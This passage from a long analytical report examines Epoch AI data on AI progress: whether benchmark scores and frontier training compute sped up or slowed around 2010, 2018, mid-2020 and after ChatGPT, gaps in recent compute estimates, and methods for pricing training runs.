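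For each measure, it prepared the data in four ways. One series kept only models that beat every earlier release, and another kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two had a value for every day. One carried the current record forward until the next, and the other joined records with sloping lines, which removes the effect of more frequent releases. In the sloping version, the value on any day between two records depends partly on the later one, so it includes some information from the future. Using all four versions guards against this, because a result that depended on that information would appear only in the sloping version.

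Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to every version, where y is the score and t is the time in years:

| Curve | Formula or rule |
|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + b·t |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint, whichever has the lower BIC |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t·(b + c·ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + b·t + c·t² |
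| Power law | y = a + b·(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b·exp(c·t) |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) |

Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer. The hyperbola applies to a score, not to the logarithm of compute as in the 2024 analysis.

To compare the curves, Epoch AI used a stricter form of cross-validation, which always predicts later data from earlier data instead of splitting the data at random. It fitted each curve to the earliest observations, at least four or five, measured the errors on later ones, then added one observation and repeated the process. It measured errors at the next release and over the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose the 6-month figure as its main result in advance, so it could not pick the horizon with the most striking answer.

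Epoch AI also tested how easily the top-ranked curve could change. It dropped one observation at a time, or one block of 10% of the days for the daily series, and counted among the best any curve that beat the top-ranked one in at least 5% of these trials. It describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, and using separate trends for reasoning models and other models did best across the measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI concluded that progress had sped up but could not give a precise rate.

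The winning curve benefits from hindsight, and none of these checks removes that advantage. Epoch AI grouped the models into reasoning and non-reasoning after it was known that progress had picked up when reasoning models appeared. The same hindsight makes ChatGPT's release date hard to test. Epoch AI also noted that developers had changed other things in the same few months, including how much computing power models used to answer questions.

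On WeirdML, a single line did best. Epoch AI suggested this was because recent training had not focused on tasks like these, where a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. But the benchmark had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so even a real change of slope would have been hard to detect.

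## Where do the compute series break?

For the years before ChatGPT, analysts have reported three main breaks in the growth of training compute: a speed-up around 2010, a slowdown among the largest models around 2018, and a slowdown among the largest language models in mid-2020.

### The speed-up around 2010

Histories of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, often begin in September 2012, when AlexNet far outperformed earlier image classifiers. Sevilla and colleagues started in 2010 instead. They noted that researchers had trained image networks on graphics chips (GPUs) since at least 2006, and that by 2010 some networks had up to nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight. The leading speech recognition groups also came to expect major advances from deep learning between 2009 and early 2012.

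AlexNet does not appear to have been a turning point in compute. In Epoch AI's later list of notable models, it used 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a vision model from two months earlier. That was about nine times as much as a language model from September 2010 used, which is growth of only 3x a year.

The choice between the two dates hardly changes the growth rate:

| Start of the later period | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
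|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 21.3 months (19 models) | 5.6 months (98 models) |
| 2012 | 19.6 months (26 models) | 5.7 months (91 models) |

Moving the cut from 2010 to 2012 shifts only seven models from the later group to the earlier one. They are a small part of the later group, and they slightly shorten the earlier doubling time because they already belong to the fast-growing period. With a cut at 2010, the later fitted line starts about 5 times higher than the earlier one ends, compared with about 30 times higher with a cut at 2012. The larger gap suggests that growth had picked up before 2012, but the early line is fitted to too few models to be sure.

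The speed-up is clear even though its date is uncertain. Growth rose from about 1.5x a year to 4.4x, and the 95% intervals for the doubling time are far apart (16 to 31 months before 2010, 5.0 to 6.2 after). If compute had kept doubling every 20 months, it would have grown about 150-fold between 2010 and 2022, whereas Sevilla's fitted line rises about 60 million-fold.

It is unclear whether growth changed at a particular date. Epoch AI suggested in 2024 that the difference between the periods before and after 2010 could reflect smoothly accelerating growth, in which case any break date is only a convenient place to divide the curve.

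### The slowdown around 2018

In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI fitted the running top ten with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go programs that distort many compute trends. The table compares a single line with fits that have a kink or a jump, and its last column gives the average squared error on AI models left out of the fit.

| Go programs | Shape | Growth after the break | Date of the break | BIC gain over the line | Held-back error |
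|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included | Single line | 5.3x a year throughout | | | 0.74 |
| Included | Kink | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | January 2018 (December 2016 to January 2018) | 37.9 | 0.63 |
| Included | Jump | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) | June 2018 (December 2016 to April 2019) | 44.2 | 0.60 |
| Excluded | Single line | 5.3x a year throughout | | | 0.53 |
| Excluded | Kink | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | January 2018 (October 2016 to August 2019) | 20.9 | 0.51 |
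| Excluded | Jump | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) | August 2018 (September 2014 to June 2020) | 19.2 | 0.54 |

Epoch AI's tables label these ranges as 90% intervals, although its text calls one of them an 80% interval.

BIC strongly supports a break. Both the kink and the jump beat the single line in all 1,000 bootstrap samples, with or without the Go programs. Cross-validation gives weaker support. With the Go programs, a break cuts the error on held-out data by 15% to 19%. Without them, a kink cuts it by only 4% and a jump slightly increases it. Epoch AI rejected a break for Google DeepMind's own models because cross-validation did not support it. By that standard, the 2018 break among the top ten is only weakly supported without the Go programs.

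The later growth rate is less certain than the existence of a break. Five years of growth at 3.3x a year multiply compute about 400 times, while five years at 4.8x multiply it about 2,600 times. The jump gives higher rates than the kink because it can treat part of the change as a one-off shift in level. For Google DeepMind's models, both shapes put the break in January 2018, but growth after it is 3.5x a year with a kink and 5.2x with a jump. The single line gives 4.9x, so the break is a slowdown with a kink and a speed-up with a jump.

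Epoch AI found that a jump beat a single line in every bootstrap sample for every N from 5 to 20. This doesn't settle whether the jump depends on the Go programs, because the test evidently included them. Its BIC gain at N = 10 was 39.6, close to the 44.2 with the Go programs and about twice the 19.2 without them.

Epoch AI's later list gives a better reason to prefer the fits without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. On that list, AlphaGo Zero no longer sets a record, and AlphaGo Master is lower still, at 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. With these estimates, the two would have ranked fifth and tenth among the models released up to then, too low to change the trend much. The 3.3x figure therefore depends on estimates that Epoch AI has since cut drastically.

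The record-setting models on the later list still slow down, but they do so in an uneven way:

- From September 2010 to September 2016, the record grew about 7x a year, ending with Google's translation system GNMT at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.
- Over the next three years it rose only 1.3x in total, to 8.7 × 10²¹.
- From September 2019 to May 2020 it rose 36-fold, to GPT-3.

Growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was then about 4.5x a year. Neither a kink nor a jump describes a stall followed by rapid growth well, which helps explain why the estimated break date moves between 2016 and 2019. The stall doesn't depend entirely on GNMT, whose compute estimate includes a large guessed multiplier. Without GNMT, the record would still have risen only 4.6x in the three and a half years from January 2016.

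### No slowdown among all notable models

Among all notable models, neither a kink nor a jump fit reliably better than a single line. The best-fitting kink is in December 2018, within a year of the top-ten kink, but growth speeds up after it instead of slowing down. It grows 5.6x a year after the kink, compared with 4.1x for the single line. The interval for the kink's date runs from November 2013 to October 2023, nearly the whole series.

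The same database thus shows a slowdown under one definition and none under another. The two results are compatible because the top ten tracks the upper edge of the field, while the line through all notable models tracks its middle. Before GPT-3, compute grew 6.9x a year for the top ten and 3.2x for all notable models. Since 2018, it has grown about 4.2x a year for the top ten, much the same as for the field. Epoch AI described frontier growth as having slowed into line with the overall trend.

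Changes in the number of releases explain only part of the slowdown. Epoch AI's later list has 5 notable models for 2010 and 20 for 2017, and Epoch counted 44 for 2023. With the lognormal scatter assumed earlier, the rising counts add about 0.20 OOM a year to the growth of the top ten before 2017 and 0.16 after it. That difference of 0.04 OOM is less than half of the 0.10 OOM fall from 5.3x a year to 4.2x. Even this overstates the share due to release counts, because the 5.3x rate includes the slower years and so understates the fall.

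The lack of a reliable break doesn't prove that growth was constant, because notable models scatter far more widely around their trend than the top ten do (about 1.8 orders of magnitude, versus 0.7 for the top ten without the Go programs).

### Lohn's version of the slowdown

Lohn found a slowdown in Epoch AI's data a few months before Epoch AI did. He includes models with at least 10% of the previous record holder's compute. Epoch AI's footnote, however, describes these models as "within 10%" of the record, which would normally mean at least 90% of it and would leave far fewer models.

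A kinked line scored 32 points better than a straight one on the Bayesian information criterion, where Lohn counts 5 to 10 points as strong evidence. Using the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters less heavily, he put the chance that the straight line was better at one in fifty million. Both tests compare only these two shapes and take the compute estimates and the choice of models as given. Lohn doesn't mention leaving out the Go programs, although his rule is especially sensitive to outliers.

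Lohn gives no date for the kink in his text, and "after around 2017" is Epoch AI's description of his result. As evidence of the slowdown, he cited the intervals between OpenAI's GPT models, which lengthened from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. The longer intervals indicate slower growth only because OpenAI's steps in compute did not grow in proportion on a logarithmic scale.

Lohn's result shows that the 2018 break also appears under a second definition of the frontier, but it is not independent confirmation because he used Epoch AI's data. Lohn also said that compute for all models might be growing more smoothly than compute for the largest, as Epoch AI's comparison later suggested.

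### Language models in mid-2020

Compute for the running top ten language models shows a clearer break. It grows 10.0x a year when fitted with a single line, but with a kink in June 2020 it grows 5.0x a year after that date (90% interval: 3.1x to 7.3x). The interval for the kink's date runs from April 2019 to December 2021. The kink beat the single line in 98% of bootstrap samples. It also cut the error on held-back data from 0.51 to 0.42, a much larger improvement than the 2018 kink gave with the Go programs excluded.

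If the level can shift as well, the break stays in June 2020 but later growth is 6.7x a year. Epoch AI preferred the 5x figure but acknowledged that the evidence was consistent with growth of up to 7x a year.

The timing fits the idea that language models had caught up with the rest of the field. On Epoch AI's later list, GPT-1 used about one five-hundredth as much compute as the largest model of any kind when it came out in June 2018. The fraction was about a thirtieth for Google's BERT four months later and more than a fifth for GPT-2 in February 2019, and GPT-3 set the overall record in May 2020. But GNMT, which predates Epoch AI's language series, had held the overall record in September 2016, so language models were returning to the frontier.

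The training compute of the largest language models grew 10x a year until GPT-3, then slowed. Had it kept that pace, the largest model of March 2023 would have used about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Growth slowed once language models had caught up with the largest models of any kind, which suggests that the same constraints limited both.

As with the 2018 break, the wider sample shows no reliable sign of a change. For all notable language models, a single line had the best BIC, and a line with a kink beat it in only 23% of bootstrap samples.

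### "Since 2010" and "since 2018"

For the running top ten models, the 2024 analysis puts compute growth at 5.3x a year since 2010 and 4.2x since 2018. Two nearby headlines on Epoch AI's data page in September 2025 made growth look almost unchanged because they covered different sets of models. One, which counted all notable models, put growth since 2010 at 4.4x a year. The other described what had driven growth since 2018, and the Epoch AI study behind it measured 4.17x a year for the running top ten.

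Epoch AI's page on notable models gives a growth rate since 2010 of 4.4x a year in its text but 4.7x (90% interval: 4.3x to 5.2x) in its results table, which is based on 428 models. The size of the apparent slowdown depends on which figure is compared with 4.17x.

One series can produce both of the top-ten rates because a fitted line averages the growth of all the years it covers. The average is uneven. When models are spread evenly over time, the middle years count most and the years at either end count very little. If growth in OOM a year is b₁ before a kink and b₂ after it, and a fraction f of the period comes before the kink, the slope of the single line is

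b = b₂ + (b₁ − b₂) × f² × (3 − 2f)

Suppose a series grows 6.3x a year until January 2018 and 4.2x a year afterwards. From the start of 2010 to May 2024, f is 0.56 and the formula gives 5.3x a year, the rate that Epoch AI found for the top ten. The same series gives 5.1x if the analysis starts in 2012 and 4.2x if it starts in 2018.

The end date also affects the estimate. If the imaginary series kept growing 4.2x a year until 2030, its average growth rate since 2010 would fall from 5.3x to 4.8x a year, even though the yearly rate had not changed since 2018. A falling long-run average is therefore not evidence of a new slowdown.

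Epoch AI's dashboard gives a third estimate, with compute for the top five language models growing 5x a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. This rate is higher than the 4.2x a year since 2018, but the difference does not show that growth sped up in 2020, because the two estimates cover different models and the later start leaves out most of the stall in records between 2016 and 2019.

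### Why the largest runs slowed

Epoch AI suggests that growth slowed in 2018 because developers had used up spare computing capacity. Between 2010 and 2018, most experiments were small relative to the hardware available. Once researchers saw that larger networks worked better, they could scale up training quickly by using more of the existing hardware. Training runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which take longer to obtain. Epoch AI said it was not confident in this account.

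Chip counts give some evidence of a break around 2016. AlexNet trained on two GPUs in 2012. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* gives 800 GPUs for Google's NASv3 in 2016 and 16,384 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. So chip counts grew about 4.3x a year up to 2016 and 1.5x a year afterwards. The comparison overstates early growth, because NASv3 was a search that trained many small networks in parallel, and that work is easier to spread over hundreds of chips than training one large model.

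The 10²² figure is also plausible. Nvidia's P100, a leading data-centre chip of 2016, had a peak speed of about 21 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At one-third utilisation, a run of 10²² FLOP would have needed more than 500 of these chips for a month. On Epoch AI's later list, the record for training compute stayed just below 10²² FLOP for three years. The explanation would also account for why growth did not slow among notable models in general, since most of them were far too small to need such clusters.

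In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues offered four explanations for a related slowdown, the slower growth of their large-scale models, but did not test them against one another.

The first possible cause was the global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022. They cite reports that GPUs in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times the recommended price in 2021. But the shortage began too late to cause a break in 2018, and compute for the top language models grew about 5x a year during and after it.

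Engineering difficulty is a more plausible explanation for the break. A model too large for one chip's memory has to be split across many, and the chips must exchange results constantly. Developers also cannot easily fix mistakes after a large run. OpenAI's GPT-3 team discovered only after training that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, and judged a second run too expensive. This explanation overlaps with Epoch AI's, since spare capacity ran out because large clusters are difficult to build and use.

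Budgets are a better explanation for why fast growth did not resume than for when it stopped. In *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a 2021 reply to OpenAI, Lyzhov estimated that a training run on OpenAI's old trend line would need about 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Lohn and Musser (2022) likewise concluded in *AI and Compute: How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?* that the old rate could not last long.

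GPT-4's cost provides a rough check on the slowdown after GPT-3. Suppose GPT-3 cost $4.6 million, the outside estimate that Sevilla and colleagues cite, and compute per dollar improved 1.35x a year, the rate Epoch AI uses in its study of training time. If compute had kept growing 6.9x a year after GPT-3, as it had for the top ten models before it, the largest run of March 2023 would have cost about $440 million. At the actual 4.5x a year, the cost comes to about $130 million, close to the $100 million that OpenAI said it had spent on GPT-4.

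The last explanation was that the trend had continued but companies had stopped disclosing their largest models. In the imaginary series above, growth of 6.3x a year instead of 4.2x from January 2018 to May 2024 would make the largest model 13 times as large. Applied to Gemini Ultra, that means an undisclosed run of about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by May 2024, more than the largest run known in July 2026. Smaller undisclosed models could have flattened the trend a little, but they are very unlikely to account for the slowdown.

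Compute growth can also slow more than once as spare capacity runs out. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of compute growth since 2018, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because developers would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms. On current trends, frontier language models will reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029). If training time then stopped growing and nothing else sped up to compensate, compute growth would fall from 4.17x a year to about 2.7x.

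## Did training compute speed up after ChatGPT?

In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI fitted a jump to the notable language models of June 2017 to May 2024 and found that the best date for it was November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. The fitted line after that date rises 71x a year, doubling about every two months, but this is very weak evidence of a speed-up.

### What lies behind 71x a year

The fit with a jump shows training compute for language models growing faster from 2022, but its 90% intervals are wide, running from 3.9x to 9,773x a year for the later slope and from January 2018 to November 2023 for the break date. A single line rising 9.5x a year has a BIC 12 points lower than the jump. It also predicts held-back models better, with an average squared error of 2.96 against 3.22. When Epoch AI fitted a kink to the same models, the best date was September 2019, and growth after it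 was slower, at 6.5x a year.

Two small models probably account for much of the steepness. On Epoch AI's later list of notable models, a line through the 63 language models released from November 2022 to May 2024 (including those that also handle images) rises more than 40x a year. The earliest of these, DeepMind's Mogrifier RLSTM from 3 November 2022, used 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a millionth of GPT-3's compute. Without it, the line rises 18x a year. Samsung's Fusion in Encoder came out two weeks later and used 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Without either model, the line rises about 11.5x a year, not far from the single line's 9.5x. The search probably put the breakpoint in November 2022 because Mogrifier RLSTM is such an outlier.

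The level of the line supports the same conclusion. It starts at about 10²² FLOP, below the geometric mean of about 4 × 10²² for language models of the previous ten months, so the fitted jump is a drop followed by a climb. Comparing averages avoids this problem. The typical language model of the 18 months after the cut used about six times as much compute as the typical one of the ten months before it. The midpoints of the two groups are about 16 months apart, so compute grew only about 4x a year.

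Epoch AI also measured growth among all notable models since February 2022, the date of its previous update, and found 4.4x a year. This start date has the advantage of not having been chosen to fit a story about ChatGPT. The central estimate is close to the 4.1x a year for the whole period since 2010, so it gives no sign of a speed-up. But its 90% interval runs from 1.5x to 11.8x, so the annual growth factor could have more than halved or nearly tripled. Over five years, the two ends of that interval would multiply compute by about 8 and about 230,000. Nine of the 27 months measured also came before ChatGPT. Compute varies so much among these models that a period this short could have revealed only a very large change.

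Epoch AI also asked whether Google was scaling faster with Gemini Ultra (December 2023), its first very large model after ChatGPT. It found no decisive evidence of a speed-up and judged the model consistent with Google's earlier trend.

### The same cut with newer models

Epoch AI's later list runs to September 2025, long enough to test for a change in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, instead of searching for a breakpoint. The table gives separate linear fits for models that entered the list's running top ten before and after that date. The first period starts just after GPT-3 to exclude the years when language models were catching up.

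| Models counted | June 2020 to October 2022 | November 2022 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Every model that entered the top ten | 7.3x a year (30 models) | 5.7x a year (31 models) |
| Without fine-tuned versions of earlier models | 5.9x a year (26 models) | 8.8x a year (36 models) |

Growth slows after ChatGPT in the upper row and speeds up in the lower one. The rows differ because the upper one counts seven models from the first period that the lower one leaves out. Three of them are Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM, which Google made by training its finished PaLM model further. Counting them along with PaLM includes PaLM's roughly 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP four times in 2022. This raises the end of the first period's trend line and keeps several smaller 2023 models out of the second period's.

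Leaving out fine-tuned versions is the better rule for measuring how fast new training runs grew, and Epoch AI used it in its study of the causes of compute growth. But the speed-up in the lower row is only about one standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. It also depends heavily on three 2025 runs, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Without them, growth in the second period is about 6.5x a year, little more than before ChatGPT.

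### What a line from 2020 can hide

Epoch AI's dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for the five largest language models at each date has grown 5x a year since 2020 (90% interval: 4x to 6x). This estimate comes from a single trend line, so it cannot show whether growth changed in 2022.

For a series running from January 2020 to July 2025, the earlier formula for a line fitted through a kink gives about 54% of the weight to growth before ChatGPT's release and about 46% to growth after it. The fitted line would rise 5x a year if compute grew 4x a year before the release and 6.5x after it, but also if it grew 6x before and 4x after. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to allow a break in the trend and test it. When Epoch AI did this in 2024 for the top ten language models, the break it found was the June 2020 slowdown.

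The dashboard's date is also a poor guide to how recent the underlying models are. Epoch AI reports total growth of about 10,000-fold for this trend, which would take about 5.7 years at 5x a year. At that rate, growth from the start of 2020 to November 2026 would have been about 60,000-fold. The trend therefore seems to end around 2025, about when Epoch AI's published estimates for the largest models run out.

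### Where the record starts and ends

When people talk about the scale of AI training, most have in mind the running maximum, which is the compute used by the largest training run to date. Growth estimates for this series are especially sensitive to the choice of breakpoint. Just before ChatGPT's release, the record on Epoch AI's list was Minerva's 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4 raised it about sevenfold in March 2023, and Grok 4 set the latest known record in July 2025.

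| Date of the cut | Growth from GPT-3 to the cut | Growth from the cut to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | 2.4x a year | 7.4x a year |
| GPT-4's release, March 2023 | 4.5x a year | 4.0x a year |

Moving the breakpoint by three and a half months turns a threefold rise in the growth factor into a slight slowdown, because GPT-4 falls on different sides of the two breakpoints. GPT-4's compute belongs in the earlier period if the question is whether ChatGPT changed developers' behaviour. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay on the limits of compute growth, OpenAI pre-trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. ChatGPT came out at the end of that year, so ChatGPT's success can hardly explain the size of the training run.

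The choice of last model also matters. The next table starts from GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and includes both the older and newer estimates where Epoch AI has published two. The older ones come from its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Last point | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Growth from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, February 2025 (older estimate) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 5.1x a year |
| Grok 3, February 2025 (newer estimate) | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 4.4x a year |
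| GPT-4.5, February 2025 (older estimate) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.8x a year |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 (newer estimate) | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.3x a year |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 4.0x a year |
| Grok 4's record carried flat to November 2026 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.4x a year |

An analyst measuring from GPT-4 to Grok 3 in early 2025 would have found that training compute grew 5.1x a year, faster than the 4.5x from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI has since revised one number, which lowers the 5.1x to 4.4x. The starting point is just as uncertain, because Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 relies on secondhand reports. If GPT-4 used half as much compute as estimated, growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 would be 5.4x a year instead of 4.0x.

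The 2.4x in the last row describes actual growth only if no developer trained a larger model in the 16 months after Grok 4. Poleg's chart, which samples the record monthly and ran to August 2026, has the same weakness in its most recent months, and he warns that these may change as Epoch AI adds models. The longer a record stands only because newer runs are undisclosed, the more a line through the monthly points will flatten.

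Most of this slowdown could disappear if the estimates are missing one large model. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the data centre that OpenAI and its partners were building in Abilene, Texas, would have enough chips in 2026 to train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If a model trained with that much compute had come out by November 2026, growth since GPT-4 would be 4.3x a year. Epoch AI's published estimates neither show that such a training run took place nor rule it out.

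### Why the recent years are thin

In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra that month. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes in a footnote that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025.

The gap is partly due to the methods available for estimating compute. Of the 33 models Epoch AI had identified above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, nine had high-precision estimates and eight had no figure, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. As a fallback, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. In a test on models with known compute, these inferences were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

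Epoch AI does not use this method for reasoning models, because their scores may relate differently to training compute. It also did not use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models used for comparison. Training methods had improved in the meantime, so the method would have overestimated the model's compute. Reasoning models began to appear in September 2024, so the missing figures are concentrated in the most recent part of the series, at the largest developers.

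Even for 2023, only 44 of the 70 notable base models released have an estimate of training compute, according to Epoch AI's projection of model counts. A trend line fitted to these estimates therefore excludes the other 26 models.

Small models are missing from the recent years for another reason. They seldom cost enough to qualify as notable on cost, and recent papers have had little time to collect citations. The effect is visible in Epoch AI's later list, which has fewer models for each successive year and almost no small ones in the latest:

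| Year | Models with a compute estimate | Of these, below 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 12 |
| 2024 | 54 | 2 |
| 2025, to early September | 22 | 0 |

The list is still missing small models that will qualify later, which makes a line fitted through all notable models steeper. It also lacks compute estimates for the largest closed models, which makes the line flatter, and the net effect is unknown. Small models don't affect the running maximum or the running top ten, so the missing large models are the main concern there, and recent growth is more likely to look too slow.

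Counts of final-run compute also miss most of what developers do with their chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on final runs with their total spending on R&D compute. Final runs made up 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers, over periods that ended in 2025. Their share of the arithmetic is probably higher, because final runs use chips more efficiently than experiments do.

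A low share would distort the growth rate only if it changed over time. If a company's research compute grew 4x a year while the share going to final runs halved over two years, the compute used in its final runs would grow only 2.8x a year. Denain and Wu's figure for OpenAI covers a single year, so it cannot show whether the share has been rising or falling.

### GPT-5 and the flagship series

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in where extra compute was most useful. Until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training, the further training that follows. The techniques behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates,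 very roughly, that they let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold and still match the earlier performance.

OpenAI could in principle have applied these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, because post-training at that scale requires many experiments and suitable training tasks, and rivals such as Anthropic were already ahead in coding. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the final training run probably shrank while total research compute grew.

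GPT-5's effect on the frontier depends on how the frontier is defined. In a series of OpenAI's flagship models, GPT-5 breaks the pattern of roughly 100-fold increases in training compute between whole-number versions. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. GPT-5 doesn't change the running maximum, because it used less compute than the record. It would enter a running top five if it used more than about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and would then lower the recent end of the trend line.

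If "frontier" means the most capable models, growth since GPT-4 has been much slower still. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of less than 1.6x a year. Over the same period, the training compute of the most compute-intensive models grew about 5x a year. Epoch AI cites Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as a very large model that did not beat its rivals. Epoch AI says this model used more than three times GPT-4's training compute, but its own estimates put the figure at about 2.5 times.

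The shift to post-training could also produce an apparent speed-up later. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Suppose post-training starts at 1% of pre-training compute and pre-training stays constant. At that rate, total training compute would rise about 9% in the first four months, 82% in the next four and more than fivefold in the four after that. Growth in the total would accelerate sharply even though post-training compute grew at a constant rate. Epoch AI expected that developers could not sustain this pace for much more than a year, and that growth in total training compute would return towards its earlier trend.

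A model's training compute is also becoming harder to define. A developer may use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. If so, the drop in compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 may be smaller than it looks.

### Counting chips instead of runs

Estimates of the chips a company uses avoid most of these problems, because they do not depend on which models it releases or what it discloses about them. OpenAI has published the power capacity of its data centres, which was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips:

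| End of year | OpenAI's compute (H100 equivalents) | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 3.7x |
| 2025 | 1,743,000 | 4.5x |

That is about 17-fold growth in two years, or 4.1x a year, similar to the growth of the largest training runs. The rise from 3.7x to 4.5x is too small to count as a speed-up. OpenAI's figure of 0.2 gigawatts is rounded, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, and Epoch AI had to assume which chips the company was using. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned that there was too little evidence for a stable trend line.

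The total also includes the compute OpenAI uses to run its products. Epoch AI estimates that research and training used about half of the total in 2025 and a larger share in 2024, so compute for research and training grew less than 4.5x in 2025. If the 2024 share was two-thirds, for example, compute for research and training grew about 3.4x.

*Slowdown After 2028* tracks the largest systems used for training, not a company's whole stock of compute. It estimates peak speeds of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022, 10²⁰ for the systems of 2024 and about 1.1 × 10²¹ for the one planned for 2026. Peak speed therefore grows about 3.55x a year over the four years, at 3.7x a year from 2022 to 2024 and 3.3x from 2024 to 2026. A commenter on the essay reached a similar rate of about 3.4x a year by multiplying expected growth in chip performance, chip production and the share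 of chips going to one training run.

Neither series can directly show whether growth sped up after ChatGPT, because one starts in the year of its release and the other a year later. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates OpenAI's total compute from 2018 to 2025 and shows roughly exponential growth throughout. A large, lasting change in the growth rate at the end of 2022 would be hard to reconcile with that, though a rise from 4x to 5x a year could easily go unnoticed.

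## Did spending speed up after ChatGPT?

Spending on AI grows more slowly than compute because a dollar buys more computation every year. If training compute grows 5x a year and compute per dollar grows 1.4x, the cost of a training run grows about 3.6x. Like estimates of compute growth, estimates of spending growth depend on the choice of sample and dates, but they also depend on what counts as a cost.

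### Pricing a training run

The most detailed study of training costs is by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They started from the price of the chips, multiplied it by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and by another 1.23 for the network that connects the servers. They then charged each training run only for the value that this hardware lost while the run lasted:

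cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours / 8,760 × 0.14 × ln 10

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and the 0.14 is the yearly loss of value in orders of magnitude. Cottier and colleagues set that loss equal to the rate at which chips' performance per dollar improved. Hardware that costs $20,000 per chip is worth about $14,500 after a year, and a 90-day run starting then uses up about $1,150 of that. They also added the cost of electricity.

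The result is much lower than the cost of buying the hardware. For GPT-4, the training run comes to $40 million and the hardware to about $800 million. Estimates for single models are typically accurate to within a factor of three or four, or five for models trained on Google's own chips. They may also be too low. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B implies a cost of about $2 million, but Cottier and colleagues' method gives $0.7 million. Such underestimates affect the growth rate only if they change over time.

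Their sample was the running top ten from October 2015 to December 2023, without fine-tuned versions of other listed models. The growth rate hardly depends on the cost measure, but it does depend on whether the sample includes models trained on Google's chips:

| Cost measure | Models | Growth factor | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost hardware value plus energy | 41 | 2.4x a year | 2.0x to 2.9x |
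| The same, without models trained on Google's chips | 22 | 3.0x a year | 2.4x to 3.7x |
| Cloud rental prices | 36 | 2.5x a year | 2.1x to 3.1x |
| Purchase price of the hardware | 40 | 2.5x a year | 2.1x to 3.0x |

(Epoch AI's summary of the study, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), counts 45 models and also gives 2.4x.)

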